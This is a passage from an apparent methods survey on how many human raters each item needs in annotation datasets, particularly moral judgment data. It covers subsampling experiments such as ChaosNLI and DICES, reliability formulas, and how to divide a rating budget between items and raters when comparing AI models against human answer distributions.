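Groups can be stable without being real. If raters range evenly from lenient to strict and have each judged hundreds of items, a cut in the middle will fall in almost the same place each time they are clustered. Hennig and Lin found this problem in data on the daily methadone doses of 314 patients. A common rule accepts the largest number of groups whose stability score is above 0.8. The real data met this threshold for two groups with one of three clustering methods, but data simulated without groups could meet it with all three. Together, the comparisons gave no evidence of real groups. A stability test can therefore detect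 groups that come from noise, but detecting a stable cut through a continuous scale requires comparison with data simulated without groups.

### Modelling the counts instead of the shares

K-means uses only an item's shares, so it treats an item with answers of 7/1/2 the same as one with 70/10/20. A *multinomial mixture*, such as the earlier one of settled and contested items, uses the counts to estimate the probability that an item belongs to each class. If divided and approved items are equally common, an item with counts of 7/1/2 has a 70% probability of being approved, and one with 70/10/20 has a 99.98% probability. Publishing these probabilities is better than publishing group labels alone, because readers can see which items might belong to another group.

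*More Labels or Cases?* (Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues, 2024) fitted such a model to 1,514 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a hundred people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers then redrew the data 50 times and checked how far the borders between the classes moved. With 1,000 items and five raters each, the borders moved a lot. With 25 raters each they were fairly stable, and adding raters beyond 50 changed little. Reducing the number of items did less harm. With a hundred raters each, 500 items gave almost the same borders as the full set.

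Twenty-five raters may not be enough for moral items, because the three classes that Gruber and colleagues found were at least 0.59 apart in total variation distance, about three times the distance between divided and approved items. Stable borders between classes also don't guarantee that each item is in the correct class. Nor do they show that three is the right number of classes, because Gruber and colleagues fixed that number in advance, with one class for each possible answer. For moral items, a researcher can fit the mixture with one, two, three and more classes and test each version on held-out answers. The Dirichlet-multinomial model should be among the candidates, so that smooth variation between items isn't mistaken for separate kinds.

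## What experiments on heavily rated items found

Researchers can also use experiments to find how many raters they need. They take items that many people have judged and draw a small random subset of each item's raters. They calculate a result from the subset, such as the answer shares or the amount of disagreement, and compare it with the result from all the raters. Repeating this at several subset sizes shows how quickly the results approach those from the full set as the subset grows. Because the method uses real answers, researchers don't have to assume how people divide on the items.

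### Why subsets look better than they are

The full set of raters is also a sample. If the population divides 60/20/20 on an item, the shares among 100 raters are off by a total variation distance of about 0.05 on average, and a subset that matched those raters perfectly would be off by just as much. As subsets grow, they always converge on the set they come from, even if that set is small or comes from the wrong population, so convergence doesn't show that the full set is representative. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) nonetheless concludes from this kind of convergence that its full sample represents what a survey of all users would find.

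Subsets also overlap with the set that serves as the standard. Researchers usually draw raters without replacement, so a subset of 80 from 100 raters contains four fifths of the full set and can hardly differ from it. If the full set has M raters, the average distance between a subset of K raters and the full set is about the subset's real error multiplied by

√(1 − K/M)

For a 60/20/20 population and a full set of 100, this gives:

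| Raters in the subset | Average distance from the full set | Average distance from the population |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 80 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.05 |

A researcher who wanted an average error of 0.05 would conclude from the middle column that about 51 raters are enough, but it takes about 106. Dividing the measured distance by √(1 − K/M) corrects this. For answer shares, drawing with replacement, so that the same rater can come up twice, works almost as well. The overlap matters little when the subset is a small part of the full set. The measured distance is 5% too low for ten raters out of 100, but 29% too low for ten out of 20.

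*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses the method to check a score that measures how ambiguous a written policy is. It ranks 20 policies using 20 cases and 30 raters, then repeats the ranking with 100 random subsets for each smaller combination of cases and raters. A subset's ranking must match the full ranking once the subset includes every case and rater. The raters in this check are also language models, so it can't show how many human raters the score requires.

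### ChaosNLI and its hundred raters per item

Much of the evidence comes from ChaosNLI, a dataset about inference between sentences, not morals. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 answers for each of 3,113 pairs of English sentences. Raters decided whether the second sentence was definitely correct given the first, definitely incorrect, or neither. The 1,514 sentence pairs that Gruber and colleagues sorted into classes come from this dataset.

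The pairs are not typical, because Nie and colleagues chose them from two older datasets for having only three of the five original raters agree. In one pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the second sentence states that she is listening to music. Three of the original five raters called this definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new ones answered "neither". The most common answer changed for 25% of the pairs from one dataset and 32% of those from the other, so a three-to-two vote is weak evidence of what most raters would answer. These figures don't measure how often five raters get the most common answer wrong on ordinary items, where the vote is usually less close.

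Nie and colleagues also filtered their raters strictly. They tested each worker before and during the job on pairs that more than 95% of people had agreed on. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test, and the researchers later blocked 14% for too many unusual answers. This filter is reasonable when raters judge what a sentence implies, but in a moral dataset it could remove people who sincerely hold rare views, which would make the remaining raters look more united than the population.

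Nie and colleagues tested how well 100 answers represent the wider pool of workers by putting 200 pairs from each source to 100 new people. The original and new panels had the same most common answer for 94% of the pairs from one source and 86% from the other, so even with 100 raters, the most common answer sometimes depended on who was asked.

They also compared the panels' shares by *Jensen–Shannon distance*, a measure related to KL divergence that stays finite when nobody gives one of the answers. The average distances were 0.061 and 0.070. Under the multinomial model, two random samples of 100 from one population would be about 0.063 apart if no answer is very rare. The panels therefore differed by about as much as expected from sampling error, which is good evidence that the formulas for single items work on real answers.

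### Ten raters for the shares, twenty to fifty for disagreement

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used ChaosNLI to test how many raters per item an AI model needs to learn from. Kohli trained a small language model on 2,179 sentence pairs to predict the share of raters who chose each answer, then tested it on 467 other pairs. The training shares came from random subsets of 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 raters, or from all 100. Kohli ran the training 25 times per subset size, using five random starting points and drawing five subsets for each.

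Kohli scored the predictions in two ways. *Distribution match* is the KL divergence between the shares of people giving each answer and the predicted shares. *Disagreement ranking* is the correlation between the entropy of people's answers and the entropy of the predictions, so it measures how well the model predicts which pairs divide people. As a baseline, Kohli trained the model on only the most common answer to each pair. Training on the answers of all 100 raters instead lowered the divergence from 0.232 to 0.135 and raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.65. The next table shows how much of that gain was achieved with fewer raters. It includes a similar test on DICES-990, the chatbot safety ratings, where the full set was 58 raters.

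| Raters per training item | ChaosNLI, distribution match | ChaosNLI, disagreement ranking | DICES-990, distribution match | DICES-990, disagreement ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

With ten raters, distribution match on ChaosNLI reached 87% to 95% of the full gain, depending on the starting point, while disagreement ranking reached only 65% to 80%. Ranking passed 90% at 20 raters for two of the five starting points and at 50 raters for the other three. Kohli concludes that about ten raters are enough for distribution match and 20 to 50 for disagreement ranking. A larger model did worse on ranking at 20 raters, with 78% of the gain, but reached 98% at 50 raters.

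Kohli argues that KL divergence depends mostly on the largest share, which a few raters estimate well, while entropy also depends on the rarer answers. This is probably right, but the baseline also matters, because a model trained on single answers is far too confident and any change that makes it less confident improves the match. Kohli also tested *label smoothing*, which moves the same small part of the probability to the other answers on every item. It needs no extra ratings and uses no information about which items divide people, yet it achieved more than half of the gain in distribution match, though it did not improve disagreement ranking. Much of the 81% at three raters may therefore come from making the model less confident on every item.

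Adding 1/3 to each answer count before calculating the shares also helped. With ten raters, this lowered the divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, close to the 0.136 that the same model reached with all 100 raters. But with three raters, adding 1 to each count raised the divergence from 0.160 to 0.209.

Overlap is less of a problem here than in a direct comparison of shares, because Kohli trained and tested the model on different items. In a separate check, Kohli trained on 80 raters and scored the predictions against the other 20. Learning from shares still beat label smoothing, but this check didn't compare subset sizes. Kohli always used all 100 raters on a further 467 pairs to decide when to stop training, so a project with only ten raters on every item would probably do somewhat worse than the table suggests.

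The DICES-990 test supports the general pattern, though Kohli calls it exploratory. It used two possible answers instead of three, fewer items, and a model with no earlier training on the task. The 100% figure comes from a single training run. Disagreement ranking rose from 93% at 50 raters to 100% at 58, which is too large a jump for eight extra raters to explain, so these percentages could easily be off by several points.

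### Why ten raters still don't describe one item

Kohli's dataset has ten judgments per item, 21,790 in total, and the model learned from all of them together. Suppose 50 of the training pairs are so similar that people split 60/20/20 on each. With ten raters, the shares for any one pair are off by 0.16 on average, but the errors go in different directions. A model that treats the 50 pairs alike in effect learns from 500 answers, which reduces the average error to about 0.02. Anyone who looks up a single pair in the dataset still gets shares that are off by 0.16 on average.

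In Kohli's data, the share of ten raters who gave a less common answer differed from the share among all 100 by about seven percentage points on average. The entropy of an item's answers from a subset of raters correlated with its entropy among all 100 at only 0.44 for three raters, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for twenty. These correlations are slightly too high because the 100 raters include the subset.

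The model's predictions for new items could not replace a large panel either. After training on 100 raters per item, the model had an average divergence of 0.135. Seven raters would do about as well on an item that divides people 60/20/20, if the researcher added 1/3 to the count for each answer. The model's correlation for ranking items by disagreement was 0.65, between the correlations for three and ten raters.

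### What it means to be worth a number of raters

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) generalized this kind of comparison in *Survey Equivalence*. For each item, they set one rater aside and combine the answers of k others, chosen at random, to predict that rater's answer. The average score over many draws shows how well k raters predict another person. Plotting this score against k gives the *power curve*. They also score a classifier, a program that assigns answers to items, against the same set-aside raters. If its score equals that of five combined raters, the classifier is worth five raters.

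The result needn't be a whole number. A classifier equivalent to 4.77 raters does as well as a survey that asks five people about 77% of the items and four about the rest. The rater who serves as the standard is never among the k, which avoids the overlap problem. With ten raters per item, this leaves nine, so the curve can extend to k = 9.

In examples from Resnick and colleagues, a program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 7.63 raters, and one that judges the credibility of news events was worth 0.48. The 7.63 is quite uncertain because the power curve is nearly flat there, so a small change in score moves the result by several raters. They also tested whether Reddit votes predict which of two images a person will prefer. Hundreds or thousands of people may have voted on an image, but knowing which image had the higher score was worth only 2.39 independent raters.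 Reddit shows popular posts to more people, so later votes partly follow earlier ones.

The results depend heavily on how researchers combine the k answers. If they use the raw share, one person's preference becomes a prediction that nearly everyone agrees, and the scoring rule heavily penalizes such confidence. On the Reddit images, raw shares did worse than guessing until there were about nine raters. Resnick and colleagues recommend using the other items to learn what usually follows a given set of answers, much like the shrinkage described earlier. In a simulated example, a classifier was worth 1.96 raters by this method but 6.32 with raw shares. A claim that a model is "worth six raters" therefore means little without the method used to combine the answers.

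A model's estimate of the shares may be less accurate than its score suggests. On a divided item, single answers are hard to predict even with exact knowledge of the population's shares. If people split 60/40, predicting 60/40 gives an average loss of 0.97 bits, and predicting 70/30 gives 1.00. That ten-point error is serious for a dataset of distributions but barely changes the score. In the simulated example, nine raters supplied 88% of the information that exact knowledge of the shares would give about the next person's answer.

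Random clicking by raters makes a classifier look better, because it then takes more raters to predict as well as the classifier does. So on contested moral items, a mediocre model could match many raters simply because one rater's answer is a poor predictor of another's.

Huang and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o is worth about 58 survey respondents, but in a different sense. They treat the model as a hidden panel of real people who supply all its simulated answers, and estimate the size of that panel. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) instead measures how well ratings correlate with the average rating of other participants, which is an easier test than predicting how people divide. By that measure, GPT-5 was worth about two raters, though it did better than 29 of the 36 individual participants.

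### Stable averages and unknown distributions

Advice that 15 or 20 raters are enough often comes from studies of average ratings. *How many raters do I need?* (DeBruine and Jones, 2018) used ratings of facial attractiveness from 2,513 people. The researchers drew 100 random subsets of raters at each size from 5 to 50 and calculated Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how reliably the average rating distinguishes one face from another.

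| Raters | Median alpha | Subsets with alpha of at least 0.8 | Median correlation with the average of all 2,513 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 13% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 82% | 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.89 | 99% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 100% | 0.96 |

This is a sound use of subsampling, since 50 raters are only 2% of the full set and the overlap is negligible. The results also follow a simple formula. If r is the reliability of a single rating, the reliability of the average of K ratings is

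Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

An alpha of 0.73 with five raters implies that r is about 0.35. The formula then gives an alpha of 0.84 for ten raters and 0.89 for fifteen, so a researcher who knows r can use the formula instead of running the simulation.

Like Krippendorff's alpha, reliability depends on how much the items differ. In the earlier example, 90% of people approve of each act in one half of the dataset and 90% condemn each act in the other half. The average of five ratings then has a reliability of 0.90, which most researchers would call excellent, but the approval share for any one act still has a standard error of 13 percentage points. *Facially Expressive People are More Popular in Newly Formed Groups* relied on 20 raters per image for a stable score. That is sensible for a study that uses only averages, but 20 raters leave a margin of about 25 points when estimating the shares of three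 answers.

Even an exact average doesn't determine what share of people gave each answer. Suppose a researcher scores "unacceptable" as 0, "unsure" as 1 and "acceptable" as 2, and a thousand people judge the mother who reads her son's messages. Their average is 1.2, with a margin of error of at most about 0.06. An average of exactly 1.2 could mean that 20% answered "acceptable" and 80% "unsure", or that 60% answered "acceptable" and 40% "unacceptable", because the average depends only on the difference between the "acceptable" and "unacceptable" shares. More raters would make the average more stable, but the researcher couldn't tell which split is true without keeping the individual answers.

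In *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) had 2,716 people rate 2,941 photographs on a five-point scale from immoral to moral, and on seven other scales. Each photograph got about 35 ratings per scale. The averages were highly reliable on all eight scales, but the 95% intervals for individual photographs were typically almost a full point wide. Crone and colleagues estimate that halving that width would take four to five times as many ratings. People agreed almost completely on some photographs, while on others the standard deviation was about 1.5 points, and both kinds occurred across the moral scale.

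### What carries over to moral judgments

No published experiment seems to have drawn subsets of raters from a heavily rated moral dataset and tracked how fast the answer shares settle. Most moral datasets have too few raters per item for this. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a carefully run study with 4,318 judgments of 135 everyday dilemmas. That is 32 per dilemma, or about eight in each of its four experimental conditions. Even if all 32 raters had answered under the same conditions, the shares from a random half would be about 0.13 from the population's on an item with a 60/20/20 split. That error would seem to be only 0.09 if the half were compared with the full set, which would itself be off by 0.09.

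The sampling formulas also apply to moral judgments, because they depend on how raters are sampled, not on what the question is about. Results from ChaosNLI's second panel support the formulas for real answers. The finding that ranking items by disagreement takes more raters than predicting answer shares probably applies too, since it appeared in both inference and safety data and has a mathematical explanation.

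The thresholds of ten and 20 to 50 are much less certain, and Kohli doesn't expect them to apply generally. ChaosNLI's items had already split a panel of five, whereas a moral dataset may consist mostly of settled cases. It may also be harder for a model to predict from the text which moral cases divide people, which would make the training data for each case more important. An answer of "unsure" can cover several states of mind, unlike "neither", which has a defined meaning in an inference task. Moral raters may also be less consistent. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, individual participants gave their usual answer to controversial comparisons between 50% and 100% of the time, and only five of 52 gave the same answer every time a comparison was repeated.

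Other experiments on safety and toxicity data cover narrower questions. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos recommend 20 raters for estimating average polarization within groups, and Homan and colleagues used simulations to study comparisons between AI models.

A direct test on moral judgments would be affordable. Fifty dilemmas with 500 raters each would require 25,000 judgments, about 3% of the number Crone and colleagues collected. On an item with a 60/20/20 split, the distribution from all 500 raters would differ from the population's by only about 0.02 on average, and a subset of 50 raters compared with the full set would look 5% more accurate than it is.

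## Dividing a fixed budget between items and raters

A budget of 5,000 ratings can cover 5,000 dilemmas with one rating each, 1,000 with five each, or 50 with a hundred each. Most of the experiments on heavily rated items kept the number of items fixed, so they don't show which division is best. Kohli, for example, compared ten raters with a hundred on the same 2,179 sentence pairs, but did not compare ten raters on each of those pairs with one rater on each of 21,790 pairs.

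### Averages need many items

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people answer "acceptable" across all dilemmas of a certain kind. If every rating comes from a different person, the variance of her estimate is

item variance/N + within-item variance/(NK)

With N items and K raters per item, the variance of the estimated average approval share is the item variance divided by N, plus the within-item variance divided by NK. The item variance measures how much the approval share differs between dilemmas, and the within-item variance measures how much people differ on the same dilemma. (If the same people judge many items, differences between raters add a third term.) The budget fixes NK, so the second term is the same however the budget is divided. The first term grows as N falls, so one rater per item is best for estimating an average.

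The next table is based on assumed approval rates that average 50% across dilemmas, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The last column shows the average total variation distance between the observed and population shares for an item that divides people 60/20/20.

| Raters per item | Items | Standard error of the average approval share | Average error in one item's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
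| 1 | 5,000 | 0.7 points | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.0 points | 0.23 |
| 20 | 250 | 1.7 points | 0.12 |
| 100 | 50 | 3.6 points | 0.05 |
| 500 | 10 | 7.9 points | 0.02 |

One rating per dilemma gives the best estimate of the average across dilemmas but almost no information about any single one. It doesn't even show whether people disagree. If 60% of the ratings are "acceptable", that could be because people split 60 to 40 on every dilemma, or because everyone approves of the same 60% of the dilemmas and condemns the rest.

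Estimating the average pairwise disagreement takes at least two raters per item. About five make the best use of the budget if disagreement varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.15 and each item has the sampling error of one with a 60/20/20 split. A designer who wants both a precise average and precise distributions for some dilemmas can divide the budget. Half of the 5,000 ratings could go to 2,500 dilemmas with one rater each, which gives a standard error of 1.0 points for the average. The other half could go to 50 dilemmas with 50 raters each.

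Items also cost money, because someone has to write and check them. The best K for an average is then

√((cost of an item/cost of a rating) × (within-item variance/item variance))

In the example, the within-item variance is three times the item variance. If preparing a dilemma costs as much as 12 ratings, the best K is √(3 × 12), or 6.

### Finding the better of two models

Three linked studies by researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google examine a different use of ratings, deciding which of two AI models is closer to human answers. Homan and colleagues fitted a simulator to seven datasets of ratings on an ordered scale. For each simulated item, the simulator draws an average and a spread from distributions that resemble the dataset's, then draws K human ratings. Model A's K ratings come from the same distribution as the human ratings, so no model could do better. For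 model B, the simulator first shifts the item's average up or down by a random amount of at most ε.

The researchers score both models against the human ratings and record A's lead. They repeat this thousands of times, then do the same with the two models' ratings mixed, so that neither model is better. The p-value is the average share of mixed runs that produce a lead at least as large as A's.

The next table gives the smallest budget that brought the p-value below 0.05, with the best K at that budget in brackets. The measure is *mean absolute error*, here the average distance between a model's mean rating for an item and the human mean.

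| Ratings | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 10,000 (100) | 2,000 (100) | 500 (50) |
| Offensiveness of tweets | 100,000 (100) | 20,000 (100) | 2,500 (50) |
| Amazon products | 40,000 (100) | 4,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) |
| Hate speech about Brexit | not reached | 100,000 (100) | 10,000 (100) |
| Abuse of chatbots | 40,000 (100) | 10,000 (100) | 2,000 (50) |
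| Misogyny in Arabic tweets | 100,000 (100) | 20,000 (100) | 4,000 (100) |
| Hate speech in comments | 20,000 (100) | 4,000 (10) | 200 (1) |

Five to ten raters per item was rarely the best use of the budget, and a hundred often was. The variance formula favors more items, but it applies to plain averages of ratings, and mean absolute error is not one. Suppose 60% of people approve of an act, one model predicts 60%, and another predicts 70%. With five raters, the models' average errors are 17 and 20 points, because both consist mostly of sampling error. With a hundred raters, they are 4 and 10 points. Adding raters widens the gap between the models by reducing the sampling error on each item, while adding items only averages over that error.

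A larger difference between the models takes fewer raters to detect, so the best K decreases toward the right of the table. On the hate speech comments, one rating for each of 200 comments was enough at ε = 0.2.

Homan and colleagues also measured *wins*, the share of items on which A is closer than B to the human mean. They conclude that wins are best measured with more items and fewer raters, since a small change in an item's score seldom changes which model is closer. Their results support this only for large differences. At ε = 0.2, the best K was lower for wins than for mean absolute error in five of the seven datasets, but at ε = 0.1 the best K for wins was 100 in six of them.

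### Unordered answers and the choice of measure

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues adapted the method to answers that fall into categories, as moral judgments do. Their simulator works as follows:

1. It draws an item's answer shares from a Dirichlet distribution fitted to a real dataset.
2. It draws K human answers from those shares.
3. It draws K answers for model A from the same shares.
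4. It disturbs the shares by an amount that depends on ε and draws K answers for model B.
5. After N items, it scores both models against the human answers and takes the difference.
6. It repeats all this many times, with and without mixing the models' answers, to calculate the p-value.

They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 raters per item. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. The other measures are total variation distance, wins and KL divergence. These are the smallest sufficient budgets at ε = 0.3, again with the best K in brackets:

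| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2 answers) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (200) |
| DICES (3 answers) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (20) | 1,000 (300) |
| D3CODE (2 answers) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 2,500 (60) | 1,000 (100) |
| Job tweets, point of view (5 answers) | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) | 250 (1) |
| Job tweets, job changes (12 answers) | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 500 (80) | 500 (500) |

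With total variation, no more than 1,000 ratings were needed for any of the five datasets, and the best number of raters per item (K) was always well above 10. But one rater per item was best in six of the twenty combinations, three of them for accuracy. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that a test needs more items if it measures agreement with the majority and more raters if it measures agreement with the range of opinion.

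One rater per item works best for accuracy because accuracy with single answers is sensitive to the whole distribution. Suppose 80% of people answer "acceptable" and 10% give each of two other answers. Model A answers in the same proportions, and model B does too, except that it replaces 30% of its answers with random ones. With one human answer and one model answer per item, A matches 66% of the time and B 56%. With a hundred of each, "acceptable" is almost always the most common answer for the raters and for both models, so both score nearly 100% and the scores no longer show B's fault. A researcher who wants to know whether a model finds the majority's answer may not care about that fault.

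In Pandita and colleagues' simulations on the toxicity data with 2,500 ratings, the better model came out ahead on accuracy 86% of the time with one rater per item, 65% with ten and 23% with 250. The number of raters per item made less difference on total variation, where the figures were 86%, 77% and 87%.

Some of the best values of K leave very few items. With 240 raters per item, a budget of 250 ratings covers one tweet. For total variation, the best divisions in the table leave one to eight items. So few items can be enough in a simulation where model B is worse by design and all the items come from one distribution, but eight dilemmas are too few for choosing an AI model. If one dilemma in ten is contested, a random set of eight has a 43% chance of including no contested ones.

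The best number of raters per item, K, also depends on how reliability is measured. At the same budgets, the 95% interval for the difference in total variation was narrowest with one to eight raters per item, because having more items makes the measured difference vary less. The p-value was lowest with 40 to 240 raters per item, because having more raters makes that difference larger.

### Following the same raters across items

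The simulators described so far treat every answer as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption. Instead of fitting a distribution, they redrew real answers with replacement, in three ways:

- In the crossed scheme, they drew items and raters separately and used each drawn rater's answers to all the drawn items. This requires data in which everyone judged everything, such as DICES-350.
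- In the item-by-item scheme, they drew items, then drew new raters for each item from the people who had judged it. This loses track of who gave which answers.
- In the batch scheme, they drew batches of items that the same people had judged, then items and raters within each batch. This suits the toxicity data, where people judged comments in batches of 20.

Model A's answers came from another draw of raters on the same items. Model B's came from a similar draw, but the researchers changed a fraction ε of the answers at random. The next table compares the item-by-item scheme with the scheme that follows raters (crossed for DICES, batch for toxicity). It lists the smallest sufficient budget at ε = 0.3, with the best K in brackets. Mean absolute error here compares answer shares instead of mean ratings.

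| Dataset and measure | New raters for each item | Same raters followed |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxicity, KL divergence | 500 (1) | 2,500 (40) |

Accounting for which rater gave each answer made significance harder to reach. On DICES, the p-value for accuracy with 5,000 ratings rose from 0.019 to 0.045. On the toxicity data, the budget needed for significance doubled or grew fivefold for most measures. An analysis that ignores who gave each answer can therefore make a difference between models look more certain than it is.

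The effect on the best K was less consistent. On DICES, it rose from 40 to 100 for mean absolute error, and also for Jensen–Shannon distance, but stayed the same for the other five measures that reached significance under both schemes. On the toxicity data, it rose for two of eight measures. The largest K the researchers tried was 100, so the optimum for DICES may be higher.

Part of the gain from a larger K in the crossed scheme comes from having more raters overall. Every rater judges every item, so K is also the total number of raters, and with K = 1 all 1,000 ratings come from one person. A study that gives different items to different people can have many raters in total with few per item, so the rise from 40 to 100 is mainly a reason to avoid small fixed panels.

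The best number of raters per item (K) and the required budget can also differ greatly between simulators, even for the same dataset. For accuracy on DICES at ε = 0.3, *Forest vs Tree* found that one rater per item was best and 1,000 ratings were enough. With the item-by-item scheme, which also ignores who gave each answer, the best K was 40 and the budget was 5,000 ratings.

### The case for single ratings

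Earlier work often recommended one rating per item, usually for tasks with a correct answer. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, asked how to spend a budget on training data for a classifier. Using 12 datasets with known answers, they simulated workers who made random mistakes. When workers were right only 55% of the time, labeling each example several times produced a better classifier on five datasets, all with at least 100 features. Single labels did better on the other datasets.

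A classifier with more features can fit more complicated patterns, including the workers' mistakes, so it benefits more from accurate labels. Single labels worked better with larger budgets, because the mistakes average out over enough examples. In one simulation with workers who were right 75% of the time, single labels began to outperform repeated ones at a budget of about 60,000. Lin and colleagues made an exception for test sets, which they thought needed highly accurate labels.

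Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, when a test set only has to identify the better of two binary classifiers, one label per item gives the best chance of success if the budget is large enough. If each label is correct with probability q, the better classifier's measured lead is 2q − 1 times its true lead. At q = 0.75, that is half the true lead. A majority vote of three labels is correct 84% of the time and raises the measured lead to 69% of the true lead, a 1.38-fold increase. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items helps more, because it divides the standard error by √3, or about 1.73. The theorem can fail if unlabelled items are expensive or if wrong labels tend to favour the worse classifier.

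Both studies assume that each item has one correct answer and that a rater who disagrees with it has made a mistake. In Dorner and Hardt's setting, the correct answer is the one that most of the worker population would give. A model therefore gets full credit for answering "acceptable" whether 60% or 90% of people accept the act. Dorner and Hardt distinguish their work from research that treats disagreement as information.

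Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied translation, where there is no single correct score. Three professional translators rated each of 181 documents as translated by 15 English–German or 13 English–Chinese systems. They simulated smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a repeat study ranked the systems the same way wherever the first had found a significant difference. One rating per translation gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents.

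The variance formula predicts this result when documents differ a lot, because a ranking of translation systems depends on average scores. Riley and colleagues note that the best choice depends on whether raters or items add more noise, and that their raters were experts. They also found that the English–German rankings were roughly twice as stable when the same person judged every system's translation of a document as when translations were assigned freely. Using the same rater reduces rater noise without requiring more ratings, because the rater's severity affects all the systems alike.

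Spreading ratings across more items can also help when the researcher wants to predict disagreement. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few revealed answers predict the rest of a panel's answers, whereas *Forest vs Tree* and its sequel compare models. On the IEMOCAP dataset, the first additional answer for an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.58 nats and the second by only 0.22. When the aim was to predict the panel's answers across many items, spreading a fixed budget did better than concentrating it on fewer items. This was true in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 14. That aim is more like training a model on a whole dataset than publishing each item's shares.

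### What the simulations leave out

In all three simulation studies, model A matches the human answers as well as possible and model B has random errors added on every item. Real models are all imperfect, and their errors follow patterns. Language models often give one dominant answer where people disagree, so a model may do well on settled dilemmas and badly on contested ones. Comparing two such models requires enough items of both kinds, and a simulation with evenly spread errors understates how many are needed.

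The simulations also increase the number of model answers along with the number of human ones. In practice, researchers can cheaply ask a model the same question a thousand times, or ask it for the shares directly. Suppose about half of people approve of each act, model A's share is right and model B's is 10 points off. With 1,000 human ratings in total, going from 5 to 100 raters per item roughly triples A's expected lead, measured in standard errors, if each model gives only as many answers per item as there are raters. If the researcher knows the models' shares exactly, the same change increases the lead by only about 30%. The case for many raters per item is therefore probably weaker than the simulations suggest when model answers are cheap.

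The required budget grows as the chosen difference, ε, shrinks. The 1,000 ratings in *Forest vs Tree* are for ε = 0.3. In the study that followed raters, lowering ε from 0.3 to 0.2 raised the budget for mean absolute error on DICES from 1,000 to 2,500 ratings, and accuracy no longer reached significance even with 50,000. An average p-value just under 0.05 is also a fairly lenient target. If the leads are normally distributed with equal spread, about one study in four would still miss the difference.

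Redrawing real answers can't create opinions that nobody in the data expressed. Each comment in the toxicity data has about five raters, so drawing 20 answers repeats the same five people, and the simulation treats them as the whole population. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its p-values began to follow a pattern like that of the toxicity data. The low best K for toxicity may therefore reflect how few people judged each comment more than anything about toxicity. None of the three studies collected new ratings to check whether the recommended divisions work.

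These studies also focus on comparing models, whereas a pluralistic dataset has to show how people divide on each dilemma. In the hate speech data, one rating on each of 200 comments could identify the better model but would not show the distribution of opinion on any comment. If the dataset needs those distributions, the designer should first choose K for the precision each item needs and let the budget determine N. By Thompson's formula, a margin of ten points on all three shares takes 128 raters per item, so 5,000 ratings would cover 39 dilemmas.

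## Scoring an AI model against a small human sample

To measure how closely a model matches people, and not only which of two models matches better, researchers usually report the distance between the model's answer shares and the human raters' shares. Zero should mean a perfect match, but with few raters even a perfect model scores well above zero.

### Why a perfect model doesn't score zero

Suppose a population divides evenly on whether the mother may read her son's messages, and a model predicts exactly that. If 32 raters happen to split 19 to 13, the model appears to be off by 9 percentage points, although the error is in the human sample.

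If researchers sample a perfect model as often as people, its average score is the noise floor, the distance expected between two samples from one population. With two possible answers, total variation distance is simply the difference between the two "acceptable" shares. For K raters and M model answers, a perfect model's average score is about

0.80 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/K + 1/M))

where p is the population's share. If the model states its shares directly, 1/M drops out.

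| Human raters | Model answers | 50/50 item | 70/30 item | 90/10 item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 32 | exact shares | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 100 | exact shares | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The floor is highest on contested items because p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. Even a perfect model would therefore seem less accurate on items where people disagree more.

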